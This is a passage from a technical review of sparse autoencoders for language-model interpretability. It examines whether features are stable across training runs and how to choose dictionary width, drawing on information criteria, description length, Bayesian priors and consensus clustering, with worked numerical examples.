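The data also contained more information about the 20 features than the SAEs used. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which exactly one unstable entry was active and subtracted the part that the SAE attributed to the ordinary features, which should leave something close to one of the 20 true features. They sorted these remainders into 20 groups with k-means, and the group centres matched the true features better than the original entries did. The method requires knowing the number of hidden features in advance, so it brings back the problem of choosing K. When they held the new directions fixed and retrained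 the encoder, the reconstruction didn't improve.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts may have no correct list of directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values vary smoothly, such as ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for these values lie along curved shapes, which the paper calls manifolds. When the researchers moved an activation along one of these shapes, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's output also changed smoothly.

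An SAE can represent a ring of this kind with a small group of features that together span the ring's plane, reproducing each point by varying their strengths. Alternatively, it can cover the ring with local features, each active on one arc, an arrangement Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. If the points are evenly spread, rotating all the arcs by the same amount gives an equally good tiling, so two runs can learn different but equally valid features. K-means can likewise find different, equally good clusters when points are spread evenly around a circle.

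How much this lowers a stability score depends on the measure. If three directions are 120 degrees apart, turning them by 60 degrees leaves each with a best cosine of 0.5, so none match. With six evenly spaced directions, the largest possible mismatch is 30 degrees, a cosine of 0.87, so all six would match even though they cover different arcs. Comparing activations would detect the difference.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two solutions. Reconstruction kept improving until the SAEs used many more features than a shape had dimensions. Most SAEs represented years with some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. In artificial data with four shapes per input, compact groups were most common when the SAE was limited to about four active features at a time.

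The paper suggests that tiling explains seed dependence, but its main experiments examine how individual SAEs cover these shapes and don't compare seeds. If this explanation is right, judging features by stability would undervalue those that represent smooth concepts, and widening the dictionary could keep dividing a curve into shorter arcs without reaching a correct number of features.

It might then be better to compare groups of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent between seeds than single features. Bhalla and colleagues look for groups by estimating which features tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each feature is active. On Llama, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. Cosines between feature directions didn't separate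 the known groups, so matching by direction could miss agreement between groups.

### Errors that every run shares

Two runs can also agree because training pushes both towards the same mistake, such as feature absorption. Whenever one concept occurs only with another, an absorbed feature lowers the loss, regardless of the starting weights.

A low L0 has a similar effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created data with five true features, with an average of two active per input. The first tended to occur with each of the others. They started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features per input. Training moved it away from that solution, and the other four entries each took on part of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended to be absent if the others were present, the four entries took on a negative component of that direction. In a language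 model, a feature for French poetry could acquire a negative component for Harry Potter because the two topics rarely occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum, because some small change always lowers the error. The proof doesn't show that every seed reaches the same wrong dictionary. But the mixing follows correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed, so many of the mistakes should be the same across seeds.

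Correcting L0 later in training may not help if it starts too low. In their problem with a true L0 of 11, an SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and gradually moved to 11 still had many wrong features at the end, whereas one that started at 20 recovered the correct features.

A stability test would not easily detect these errors and might even score them well, since lowering k raised the stable share in the GPT-2 experiments. Song and colleagues suggest treating high agreement together with poor reconstruction as a warning that k is too low. This warning is hard to interpret when comparing widths, because a narrow dictionary reconstructs poorly anyway.

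### Making SAEs agree

Researchers can raise stability directly by restricting which dictionaries an SAE can learn. This restriction may lead to better features, or it may only leave fewer ways for training runs to differ.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. They tested it on Pythia-70M with TopK SAEs of 16,384 features and three seeds. Among features that survived training, the share with a strict match rose from less than 2% to about 35%, but roughly 90% of the features died. At k = 40, 1,699 survived. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600.

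The penalty may therefore work mainly by making the dictionary smaller. Jedryszek and Crook suspect this too, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features for comparison, so the result could be evidence for using a smaller dictionary as much as for using the penalty.

They also tested steering, in which a researcher adds a feature's direction to the model's activations to change its output. With the penalty, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. These rates count only features with a valid explanation. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If the unexplained features count as failures, the rate with the penalty is 8.0%, and chance could account for the remaining difference.

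*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes archetypal SAEs as confining each direction to the convex hull of the data, so each one must be a weighted average of actual activations. This restriction raised agreement between dictionaries on image models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations but couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

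Other SAEs order their features so that the first few must reconstruct the input reasonably well without the rest. Matching ignores order, so any gain in the matching score must come from the extra reconstruction task, which rules out some dictionaries that would otherwise fit equally well. HierarchicalTopK imposes a similar restriction. On GPT-2, it was more stable than TopK but reconstructed slightly less accurately.

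A further option is to change how training measures errors. Ordinary squared error gives little weight to directions along which activations vary only slightly, so the data may not determine features there very well. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced it with

loss = rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

where r is the reconstruction error and Σ describes how much the activations vary in each direction. The small constant λ prevents division by values near zero. At α = 0 this is the usual squared error, and raising α towards 1 gives more weight to the directions with little variation. Instability fell, but explained variance got substantially worse. Combining features from several runs avoided this loss in their experiments, but it requires training those runs first.

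Even among ordinary SAE types, which one is more stable depends on the set-up. Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, with TopK SAEs reaching an average matched cosine of about 0.80. They chose each type's settings to maximise agreement, and their ReLU SAE had many rare features with poor matches. These poor matches lower an average over all features, but might matter less in a comparison at one chosen L0.

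*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) uses "stability" in a different sense, for an SAE whose activations change only slightly when its input does. The paper achieves this by adding a penalty on squared activations, mainly to prevent features from dying. Stability in this sense doesn't imply that training with another seed would produce the same features.

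### When agreement would count as evidence

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data always give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations, up to order and sign. The requirement on activations matters because two SAEs can have the same dictionary but different activations.

Suppose a dictionary contains "right" (1, 0) and "up" (0, 1), along with (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The input (3, 3) equals 3 times "right" plus 3 times "up". It also equals the sum of the other two directions, each multiplied by about 2.24. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so two encoders could share this dictionary and still activate different features for the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that such dictionaries exist for any limit of two or more active features.

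Their main theorem gives conditions that rule this out. Both SAEs must reconstruct nearly every input with a small error. Features that are active on the same input, or on any two inputs taken together, must also be close to independent directions. Formally, a constant δ has to exist such that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for any strengths z of those features. In the example, taking "right" and "up" at 3 and the other two at −2.24 gives Dz = 0, so the condition fails for every δ below 1.

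The remaining conditions concern the data. Any two features must sometimes occur apart, some pairs of inputs must share exactly one feature, and the strengths of the active features must vary freely enough. If all these conditions hold, the differences between the two dictionaries and between their activations shrink to zero with the reconstruction error. When the researchers checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, they found that their original assumption about varying strengths was too weak, so they strengthened it.

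Based on this theory, they made three changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative activations, added a penalty for overlap between features that are likely to be active together, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output in five steps. On artificial data with 4,096 true features in 768 dimensions, the three changes together raised the average cosine between runs from 0.61 to 0.999. The comparison puts ordinary TopK at a disadvantage, because about half of the true strengths were negative and it can't represent them with a single feature.

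On Pythia-160M the benefits were smaller and less consistent. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. After features are matched between runs, overlap is the number active in both runs on an input, divided by the number active in either. The last column is the SAEBench score for removing spurious correlations.

| SAE | Squared error | Cosine between runs | Overlap of active features | Spurious correlation removal |
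|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.381 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.330 |
| Penalty on feature overlap | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.348 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.293 |

The SAE with the best reconstruction had the least agreement between runs, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to training difficulties. The SAE with the most agreement did slightly worse than TopK on all four downstream tests, so greater agreement didn't bring better features here. However, the test for spurious correlations sets features to zero, which may suit an ordinary TopK SAE better, and some of the differences on the other tests were tiny.

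The theorem does suggest when agreement between SAEs would be evidence that they have found the true features. If the model's true features form a dictionary that meets all the theorem's conditions, that dictionary could replace one of the theorem's two SAEs. A trained SAE with the same width and sparsity that also met the conditions would then have to be close to the true dictionary. Nelson and colleagues don't claim this much for real models, and they say their measurements can't establish that an SAE has recovered a particular set of true features.

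A researcher can measure an SAE's reconstruction error and the overlap between its active features, and can check how often features occur apart. The researcher has to assume that the true features meet the same conditions and that the SAE's width matches the number of true features. The assumption about width would matter less if reconstruction were perfect, because the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues shows that a dictionary with too few entries would then need at least twice as many active features on some inputs. But the SAEs in the table fail to reconstruct 15% to 18% of the squared length of their inputs. With errors that large, close agreement between two SAEs of the same width does not show that the width is right.

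## Can information criteria or description length choose the width?

Information criteria and description length need only one run at each width, while stability tests need several. They score each model by its error plus a penalty for its size, so a wider dictionary scores better only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. It is hard to decide what the penalty should count, because an SAE has a fixed dictionary but also a new set of active features for every token.

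### A charge for each parameter

The two best-known methods are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 ln L + 2q

BIC = −2 ln L + q ln N

Here L is the likelihood, the probability the fitted model gives to the data, q is the number of parameters, and N is the number of observations. The analyst fits every candidate model and keeps the one with the lowest criterion value. As Weisstein notes in *Bayesian Information Criterion*, BIC's penalty per parameter is larger than AIC's once N exceeds e², or about 7.4.

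In *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, Schwarz (1978) derived BIC as a large-sample approximation to a Bayesian choice between models. The leading terms of the approximation don't depend on the prior probabilities that a full Bayesian analysis needs, which makes BIC easy to apply.

Information criteria are often used to choose K, the number of components in a Gaussian mixture. On a line, each component has a mean, a standard deviation and a share of the points. The shares add up to 1, so the mixture has 3K − 1 free parameters. Take the earlier example of 300 points in three groups centred at 0, 3 and 10, and let each group have a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose a fourth component lowers −2 ln L by 8 by fitting chance irregularities.

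| K | Parameters | −2 ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,715 | 1,719 | 1,727 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,278 | 1,288 | 1,306 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,095 | 1,111 | 1,140 |
| 4 | 11 | 1,087 | 1,109 | 1,149 |

BIC is lowest with three components. Adding the third lowers −2 ln L by 183 and raises the penalty by 17, while adding the fourth raises the penalty by the same amount but lowers −2 ln L by only 8. AIC's penalty for the fourth component is 6, so AIC favors including it. Both criteria strongly favor K = 3 over K = 2, which the basic stability score couldn't separate.

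### BIC on the GPT-2 dictionaries

Leask and colleagues did not compute BIC for their eight GPT-2 SAEs, but their published widths and errors are enough to do it. The calculation here is new and deliberately simple. It treats the reconstruction errors as independent Gaussian noise, with the same variance in all 768 dimensions and for all 300 million training tokens. In that case

−2 ln L = 768 · N · ln(MSE) + constant

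where MSE is the mean squared error.

Each feature has 768 encoder weights, 768 decoder weights and an offset. Doubling the width from 24,576 to 49,152 therefore adds 37.8 million parameters, and with ln N at about 19.5 the penalty rises by 0.74 billion. The error falls from 1.33 to 1.21, which lowers −2 ln L by about 22 billion, roughly 30 times the rise in the penalty. The next doubling, to 98,304, raises the penalty by 1.5 billion and lowers −2 ln L by 13.7 billion. Minimizing BIC therefore selects the widest dictionary available, just as minimizing the error alone would.

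The widening would stop eventually, because the penalty doubles at every step. If each further doubling of the width gained another 13.7 billion, the best width by BIC would be 786,432 features. But this width depends heavily on the amount of text. Twice as many tokens would double the gain from widening and raise the penalty by less than 4%, so the best width for the same model would be larger.

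The choice of width also depends heavily on the assumption that tokens are independent. Leask and colleagues used sequences of up to 128 tokens, and tokens in a sequence share a context, so 300 million of them contain less information than 300 million independent observations would. If each block of 128 tokens counted as one observation, BIC would choose 12,288 features. The appropriate count probably lies between these extremes, and the chosen width changes at least eightfold across that range.

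A more basic problem is that BIC penalizes the weights but not the activations. Each token has about 42 active features, and the likelihood above takes as given which features are active and how strongly. An SAE with 1,536 features, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each of the 768 dimensions, could reconstruct every vector perfectly if it were allowed enough active features. Its likelihood would be infinite, so BIC would rank it above every dictionary in the experiment. A Gaussian mixture avoids this because its likelihood accounts for the uncertainty about which component produced each point.

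Finally, the derivation of BIC assumes that the data determine every parameter. In an SAE, the weights of a feature that never fires can change without affecting the fit, and two near-duplicate features can split the same activation between them in many ways. BIC still counts each of these weights as a full parameter in its penalty. Because the weights are not identifiable, the parameter count is a poor measure of how flexible an SAE is.

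### Charging for the activations

Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the data using the model. It can include the bits for the active features, which BIC leaves out. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) explain in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* that the original version sends the model first and then the data, and that it agrees with BIC for large samples. Dividing BIC by 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, converts it to bits. For the doubling to 49,152 features, BIC counts 52 fewer bits per token for the errors and 1.8 more bits per token for the new weights.

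Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, introduced description length as a way to choose among SAEs. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who has the decoder. For each token, the sender has to say which features are active and how strongly. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Set a tolerance, the largest acceptable loss. This can be the reconstruction error or the language model's prediction loss when it runs on the reconstruction.
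2. Train a set of SAEs that stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows, to find how many bits each one needs.
4. Calculate the description length from how often each feature takes each rounded value, including zero.
5. Keep the SAE with the shortest description.

The fourth step uses entropy, the average number of bits per message in the most efficient code. A value with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so common values get short codes and rare ones long codes. Without knowing the probabilities, one can use an approximate upper bound:

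bits per token ≲ L0 · (B + log₂ D)

B is the number of bits needed to encode the strength of one active feature, and log₂ D is the number needed to identify that feature in a dictionary of width D.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to a public SAE for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65 and about 25,000 features. With B = 7, each active feature takes 7 + 14.6 = 21.6 bits, for a total of 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits but would be more accurate, since the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

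At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but that figure comes from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. The conclusion still holds because 2,006 is more than 1,405, but the margin is much smaller.

Doubling the width adds one bit to the address of every active feature. In the GPT-2 example, each active feature then takes 22.6 bits instead of 21.6, so at equal error the wider dictionary gives a shorter description only if L0 falls below about 62, a reduction of just over 4%. Choosing by sparsity alone would favor the wider dictionary after any reduction in L0.

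The decoder adds little to the description length. With 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions, it contains 19.2 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they take 307 million bits, or about one bit per token when spread over 300 million tokens. Even with 98,304 features, the decoder takes only 4 bits per token. Description length therefore limits width mainly through longer addresses, whereas BIC limits it only through the number of weights.

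### Comparing dictionaries with different errors

The procedure requires SAEs with about the same loss, but the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues became more accurate as they widened. One way to compare them is to charge for the remaining error as well. Under the same Gaussian assumption as before, the saving in bits per token is

384 · log₂(old error / new error)

where 384 is half the number of dimensions. The table applies this to the published figures, again as a new calculation. It uses 7 bits per strength and leaves out the small cost of the decoder. Only differences in the last column matter, because the cost of the errors at 768 features would add the same amount to every row.

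| Width | Bits for active features | Bits saved on errors, compared with 768 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 584 | 0 | 584 |
| 1,536 | 695 | 113 | 582 |
| 3,072 | 788 | 202 | 586 |
| 6,144 | 858 | 284 | 574 |
| 12,288 | 904 | 345 | 559 |
| 24,576 | 926 | 396 | 530 |
| 49,152 | 958 | 449 | 509 |
| 98,304 | 1,035 | 482 | 554 |

Unlike the error and BIC, this total has a minimum, at 49,152 features. The minimum is not reliable, because most of the rise at the last doubling comes from L0, which went up from 42.4 to 43.9. Had L0 stayed the same, that doubling would have added 42 bits for longer addresses and removed 33 bits for errors, a net rise of only 9 bits.

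A more efficient code could easily remove those 9 bits. The bound gives every feature an address of the same length, but an efficient code would give common features shorter ones. If most of the features added by doubling the dictionary are rare, the average address grows by less than one bit, and a dictionary of 98,304 features or more could give the shortest description. On the other hand, the calculation counts every improvement in accuracy as a saving, however small. If small errors could be ignored, widening the dictionary would save fewer bits, which would favour a narrower one.

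The tolerance therefore affects the answer as much as the width does. For the same model and data, someone who needs very accurate reconstructions may get a different best dictionary from someone who doesn't.

### When splitting saves bits

Description length can also justify rejecting some of the feature splitting in wide dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two concepts, A and B, that are each either present or absent. An SAE can give each concept its own feature and activate both features when both concepts are present. Or it can use three features that never fire together, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for the combination. Both options reconstruct the input perfectly.

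The three-feature version always has the lower L0, but its description isn't always shorter. If a feature is active with probability p, transmitting whether it is active takes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. Suppose A and B are each present 10% of the time. If they are independent, they occur together 1% of the time, and each occurs alone 9% of the time:

two features: 2 · H(0.10) = 0.94 bits

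three features: 2 · H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.95 bits

Separate features take slightly fewer bits, even though their L0 is higher (0.20, versus 0.19 for the split version). Suppose instead that A and B occur together 8% of the time. Each is then alone 2% of the time, and the three features take 2 · H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.69 bits. The two separate features still take 0.94 bits, so splitting now saves bits. The two versions take the same number of bits when A and B occur together about 2.5% of the time, which is two and a half times as often as they would by chance.

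This rule would reject the "blue square" feature if colour and shape were independent, but it would accept a combined feature for two separate concepts that merely tend to occur together. Combining them shortens the description because the code transmits each feature separately and so can't otherwise use their correlation. This saving doesn't show that the language model has a unit for the combination.

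Absorption exposes the same weakness. Suppose "animal" is present 10% of the time and "bird" 2%, and every bird is an animal. Encoding when two separate features are active takes H(0.10) + H(0.02) = 0.61 bits. If the bird feature takes over the animal direction on birds, the animal feature is active only 8% of the time, and the total falls to 0.54 bits. Choosing the shortest description would therefore favour the dictionary whose animal feature misses birds.

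Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a different code for such hierarchies. It first transmits whether an animal is present, and mentions birds only if so. The cost is then

H(0.10) + 0.10 · H(0.20) = 0.541 bits

compared with 0.544 for the absorbed version before rounding. The intact animal feature now wins, by a tiny margin. A researcher who wants to use this code has to know or learn which features belong under which, so the description length of a dictionary depends on the structure that the code allows as well as on the dictionary.

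### Where the minimum has appeared

The idea first worked on artificial data, in a short note titled "Features as The Simplest Factorization" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). The researchers suggested defining features by the factorisation that takes the least information. They generated sparse vectors, projected them randomly into 32 dimensions, and learned dictionaries of various sizes and sparsity levels. They measured the information in both the dictionary and the activations by sorting the numbers into 100 bins and calculating the entropy.

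In the note's plot of error against total information, the curve turned back, or "bounced", where the dictionary had the true number of features. The learned directions also matched the true ones best at that size. The note presents the work as preliminary and says that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence for real features.

Ayonrinde and colleagues report such a turning point on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs directly on the images, with a target error of 0.0150, and found that about 5 bits per active feature were enough. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had features like small fragments of digits, and most of the bits went to transmitting the strengths of the many active features. Wide SAEs with a low L0 had features that resembled whole digits from the data set, and their addresses took many bits. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest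 description, with features like pen strokes that several digits could share.

The result is appealing, but the evidence that strokes are the right features is visual inspection. Images of digits are much simpler than a language model's activations, and the experiment used only one tolerance. The researchers noticed that description length began to rise at about the width where more features stopped firing, but they didn't test this systematically. They also note that training many SAEs to find the minimum takes a lot of compute, and suggest adding entropy to the training loss instead.

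An older experiment shows how flat the minimum in description length can be. Ramírez and Sapiro used description length to learn dictionaries for small image patches, counting bits for the dictionary, the active entries and the remaining errors. One version of their method starts with an empty dictionary, adds an entry in the direction that best captures the current errors, retrains, and repeats until the description stops getting shorter. Another starts with a large dictionary and removes the least used entries.

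On a standard photograph of boats, the searches ended in very different places:

| Search | Entries | Bits per pixel | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove entries from a large dictionary | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 seconds |
| Add entries, with full retraining | 34 | 5.19 | 800 seconds |
| Add entries, with brief retraining | 20 | 5.22 | 150 seconds |

The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many entries as the smallest, but its description is less than 2% shorter. All three compress the image well below its original 8 bits per pixel, so any of them would do for compression. But the criterion gives little guidance on how many distinct patterns the image contains, because the resulting dictionary size depends on where the search starts and how thoroughly it retrains.

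### Choosing the shape of a feature

Description length has been more informative about how many directions to group into a block. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the directions of a dictionary into such blocks. An active block can use all of its directions at once, so a single block can cover a curved concept, such as the orientation of a line, which an ordinary SAE would divide among many features. Reconstruction couldn't be used to choose the number of directions per block because it improved with every added direction.

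The description length includes the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, the values inside them, the remaining error, and the dictionary. Using blocks instead of single directions saves the most bits on specifying what is active. For example, with 8,192 blocks of three directions each, identifying 16 active blocks takes about 164 bits, whereas identifying 48 active features among 24,576 single directions takes about 497.

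To set the tolerance, Fel and colleagues degraded the activations of DINOv3, an image model, and checked when its performance on practical tasks dropped. Classification and segmentation did not get worse until only about 80% of the variance remained, while depth estimation needed about 90%. This method bases the tolerance on how the activations are used, and language researchers could do the same with next-token prediction.

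Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks. At the 80% level, one of their three designs gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions, and the best block size tended to fall as the number of blocks grew. The other two designs also gave shorter descriptions with blocks than with single directions. But the minima were shallow and the grid was coarse, so the researchers trust the direction of the effect but not any exact block size. They used the method to compare block sizes, not to select a width.

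### Counting the features in use

Instead of comparing widths, a researcher can train one wide dictionary and measure how much of it the data use. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, F is about 2.6. On small artificial networks, a measure of superposition based on F correlated at 0.94 with the known value. Bereska and colleagues found that this measure levelled off as the dictionary grew, provided the sparsity penalty was suitable.

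A stable F would be useful as a description of the model, but it can't show how wide a dictionary should be, because rare features have small shares and hardly affect it. Adding thousands of real but rare features could leave F almost unchanged, while splitting one common feature into several would raise it.

Another approach is to penalise the number of entries in use during training. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, minimise

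squared error + λ₁ · (sum of all activations) + λ₂ · Σ (highest activation of each entry)

The last term penalizes an entry for being used at all. An entry that is strongly active once receives the same penalty as one that reaches the same strength on thousands of inputs, so rare entries are penalized most relative to how often they are used. Zhao and colleagues regard occasional or weak entries as probable noise. That assumption may suit image compression, but in a language model a rare entry could be the feature a researcher is looking for.

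They show that this loss corresponds to the most probable solution under a particular Bayesian model, and use that model to set the penalties from the data. The estimate for λ₁ was 1.31, close to the 1.33 found by an extensive search. The tests on image patches started with 128 entries, so the method chose how many of those to use, not how many to start with. An earlier paper on the same kind of penalty, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025), interprets using fewer entries as a shorter description.

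### Letting a Bayesian model infer the size

Some Bayesian methods set no upper limit on the number of features. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible dictionaries of any size, and then use the data to infer which sizes are plausible. A common choice of prior is the Indian buffet process, which *An Infinite BART model* (2025) describes as a distribution over tables of zeros and ones with a fixed number of rows and unlimited columns. For an SAE, each row would be a token and each column a feature, with a 1 wherever the feature is active on that token.

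In its simplest form, the process fills the table one token at a time. The first token activates γ features on average. Token i then activates each existing feature with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier tokens on which that feature was active, and adds γ/i new features on average. Common features therefore stay common, and new ones appear less and less often. After N tokens, the expected number of features is

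γ · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

which is roughly γ · (ln N + 0.58).

Dictionaries are surprisingly small under this prior. Each token has γ active features on average, so γ would have to be about 42 to match the GPT-2 SAEs. The formula then gives only about 840 features for 300 million tokens, and doubling the amount of text would add 29. The data can outweigh the prior, and more flexible versions let the number of features grow faster. But someone has to choose the version, which partly replaces choosing the width.

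Computation is a bigger obstacle. With 25,000 candidate features and 300 million tokens, the table has 7.5 trillion entries. Standard sampling methods revisit the entries many times, because whether one feature should be active depends on which others are active on the same token. An SAE's encoder avoids this by scoring all features in a single step. Ramírez and Sapiro object that Bayesian dictionaries require repeated, computationally demanding optimisation and give no objective way to compare models with different priors.

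Zhao and colleagues compared a JumpReLU SAE with two earlier Bayesian methods on patches of small photographs, using 128 dictionary entries for each. The SAE had the lowest root-mean-square error, at 0.104. The error was 0.119 for the method based on the Indian buffet process and 0.127 for the one based on the beta process, a closely related prior. Even at this small size, inferring which features to use did not make the Bayesian methods more accurate than the SAE.

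The inferred number of factors can also include duplicates. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) points out that the beta process has no mechanism for identifying two nearly identical directions as redundant. The process models which features are active on each observation and places no prior on the directions. The paper instead clusters the directions, using a prior that doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance, and infers the effective number of factors from the clusters.

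## Can several runs be combined into one reliable dictionary?

A researcher who has trained several SAEs to measure stability could also use them to build a better dictionary, by keeping the features that recur across runs. Cluster analysts have combined runs this way since 2003. They call it consensus clustering, and they also use the agreement between runs to choose K.

### The consensus matrix

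Consensus clustering runs the same algorithm many times with the same K, usually on random subsamples of the data. For every pair of points i and j, it then calculates

M(i, j) = (runs in which i and j share a cluster) / (runs that include both)

An entry of 1 means that the two points are always in the same cluster, 0 means that they never are, and values in between mean that the runs disagree. Counting pairs, as Ben-Hur's method also does, avoids the need to align cluster labels.

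Four points lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 10 and D at 11. Suppose we run k-means on them ten times for each number of clusters, K. With K = 2, every run groups A with B and C with D. With K = 3, one of these pairs has to split. Either split lowers the error by the same amount, so suppose five runs separate A from B and the other five separate C from D. With K = 4, each point is in its own cluster.

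| | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(A, B) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| M(C, D) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The other four entries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of ambiguous pairs | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

To compare values of K, the analyst plots a cumulative curve, CDF(c), which gives the share of pairs whose entry is at most c. With K = 2, the curve starts at 4/6, stays flat, and jumps to 1 only at c = 1. With K = 3 it jumps at c = 0.5. A flat middle section means that the runs agree. John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, measure the flatness with the proportion of ambiguous clustering:

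PAC = CDF(0.9) − CDF(0.1)

The analyst picks the K with the lowest PAC. In the example, 2 and 4 tie, because pairs of points that are always apart count as agreement. More generally, a run with K equal clusters puts only about 1/K of all pairs together, so the entries of M average about 1/K, and at most 10/K of them can be above 0.1. PAC therefore can't exceed 10% with 100 clusters, or about 0.06% with 16,384, however badly the runs disagree.

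The original rule for reading K from the curve has a different problem. It stops increasing K when the area under the curve grows only slightly from one step to the next. But this area equals 1 minus the average entry of M, which depends only on how many pairs each run puts in the same cluster. In the example with K = 3, the area is 0.83 whether the runs alternate between the two splits or all produce the same one. With clusters of equal size, the area is about 1 − 1/K for any data, so its growth always slows after the first few values of K.

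After choosing K, the analyst clusters the points again to get the final groups, using 1 − M as the distance between points. This works best when the runs nearly agree. In the example with K = 3, either split would contradict half of the runs. Jain proves that the average of several clusterings is unique if they are all close enough together, but not necessarily otherwise.

### Stable clusters in data that have none

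By 2014, critics had shown that consensus clustering can find apparently stable clusters in data with only one group. John and colleagues showed this with a single simulated cloud of points. The proportion of ambiguous clustering (PAC) fell steadily as the number of clusters, K, rose from 2 to 10, so choosing the K with the lowest PAC would have given ten clusters.

Their remedy is to compare each PAC with the values that data without clusters would give. They first find the principal components of the real data and how much the data vary along each one. They then draw random positions from a bell curve with the same spread along each component. The result has the same correlations as the real data, but forms a single cloud. They make 100 such data sets, run consensus clustering on all of them, and calculate for each K

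p = (1 + number of simulated data sets with a PAC at least as low) / 101

A hundred simulations can't give a p-value below about 0.01, so smaller p-values are estimated by fitting a smooth distribution to the simulated scores.

John and colleagues reanalysed seven published medical data sets and found no significant evidence of clusters in two of them, although the original studies had reported seven subtypes in each. In a brain tumour data set, PAC was lowest at K = 10, the largest value they tried. The p-value was lowest at K = 4, the number of clusters in the original study.

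The correction is better at detecting that there are no clusters than at counting them. In simulations with two to six real clusters, choosing K by p-value was about as accurate as choosing it by uncorrected PAC. A second score, which compares the real PAC with the average simulated one, was about 10% more accurate, but it couldn't identify false clusters in data with a single group. John and colleagues point out that each p-value compares K clusters with a single cloud, so the method doesn't formally test four clusters against five.

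The same recipe could supply the artificial activations without sparse features that a trained baseline for SAE stability needs.

### From points to components

A dictionary describes each input with several entries, so the consensus matrix needs some adaptation. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, adapted it for non-negative matrix factorisation of tissue samples into k patterns of gene activity. In each run, they still cluster the samples, by assigning each one to its strongest pattern. They record which samples end up together and average these records over 20 to 100 random starts.

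Brunet and colleagues then build a tree by merging the samples, starting with those most often clustered together. The height at which two samples join in the tree is a second measure of the distance between them. The correlation between this distance and 1 − M is 1 if all the runs agree, and lower if they don't. They choose values of k just before this correlation falls.

On 38 leukaemia samples, the runs agreed well for two, three and four groups but less well for five. Three groups matched the known types of leukaemia, apart from two samples that most methods misplace. The fourth group was also stable, but its biological meaning was unclear. On 34 childhood brain tumours, the runs agreed for two, three and five groups but not for four or six. One of the five groups contained seven of the nine tumours of a known subtype, and a search that tried only two, four and eight groups would have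 missed it.

This measure is biased too. John and colleagues found that it favoured K = 2 on data without clusters and chose K = 2 for four of the five real data sets on which they compared the methods.

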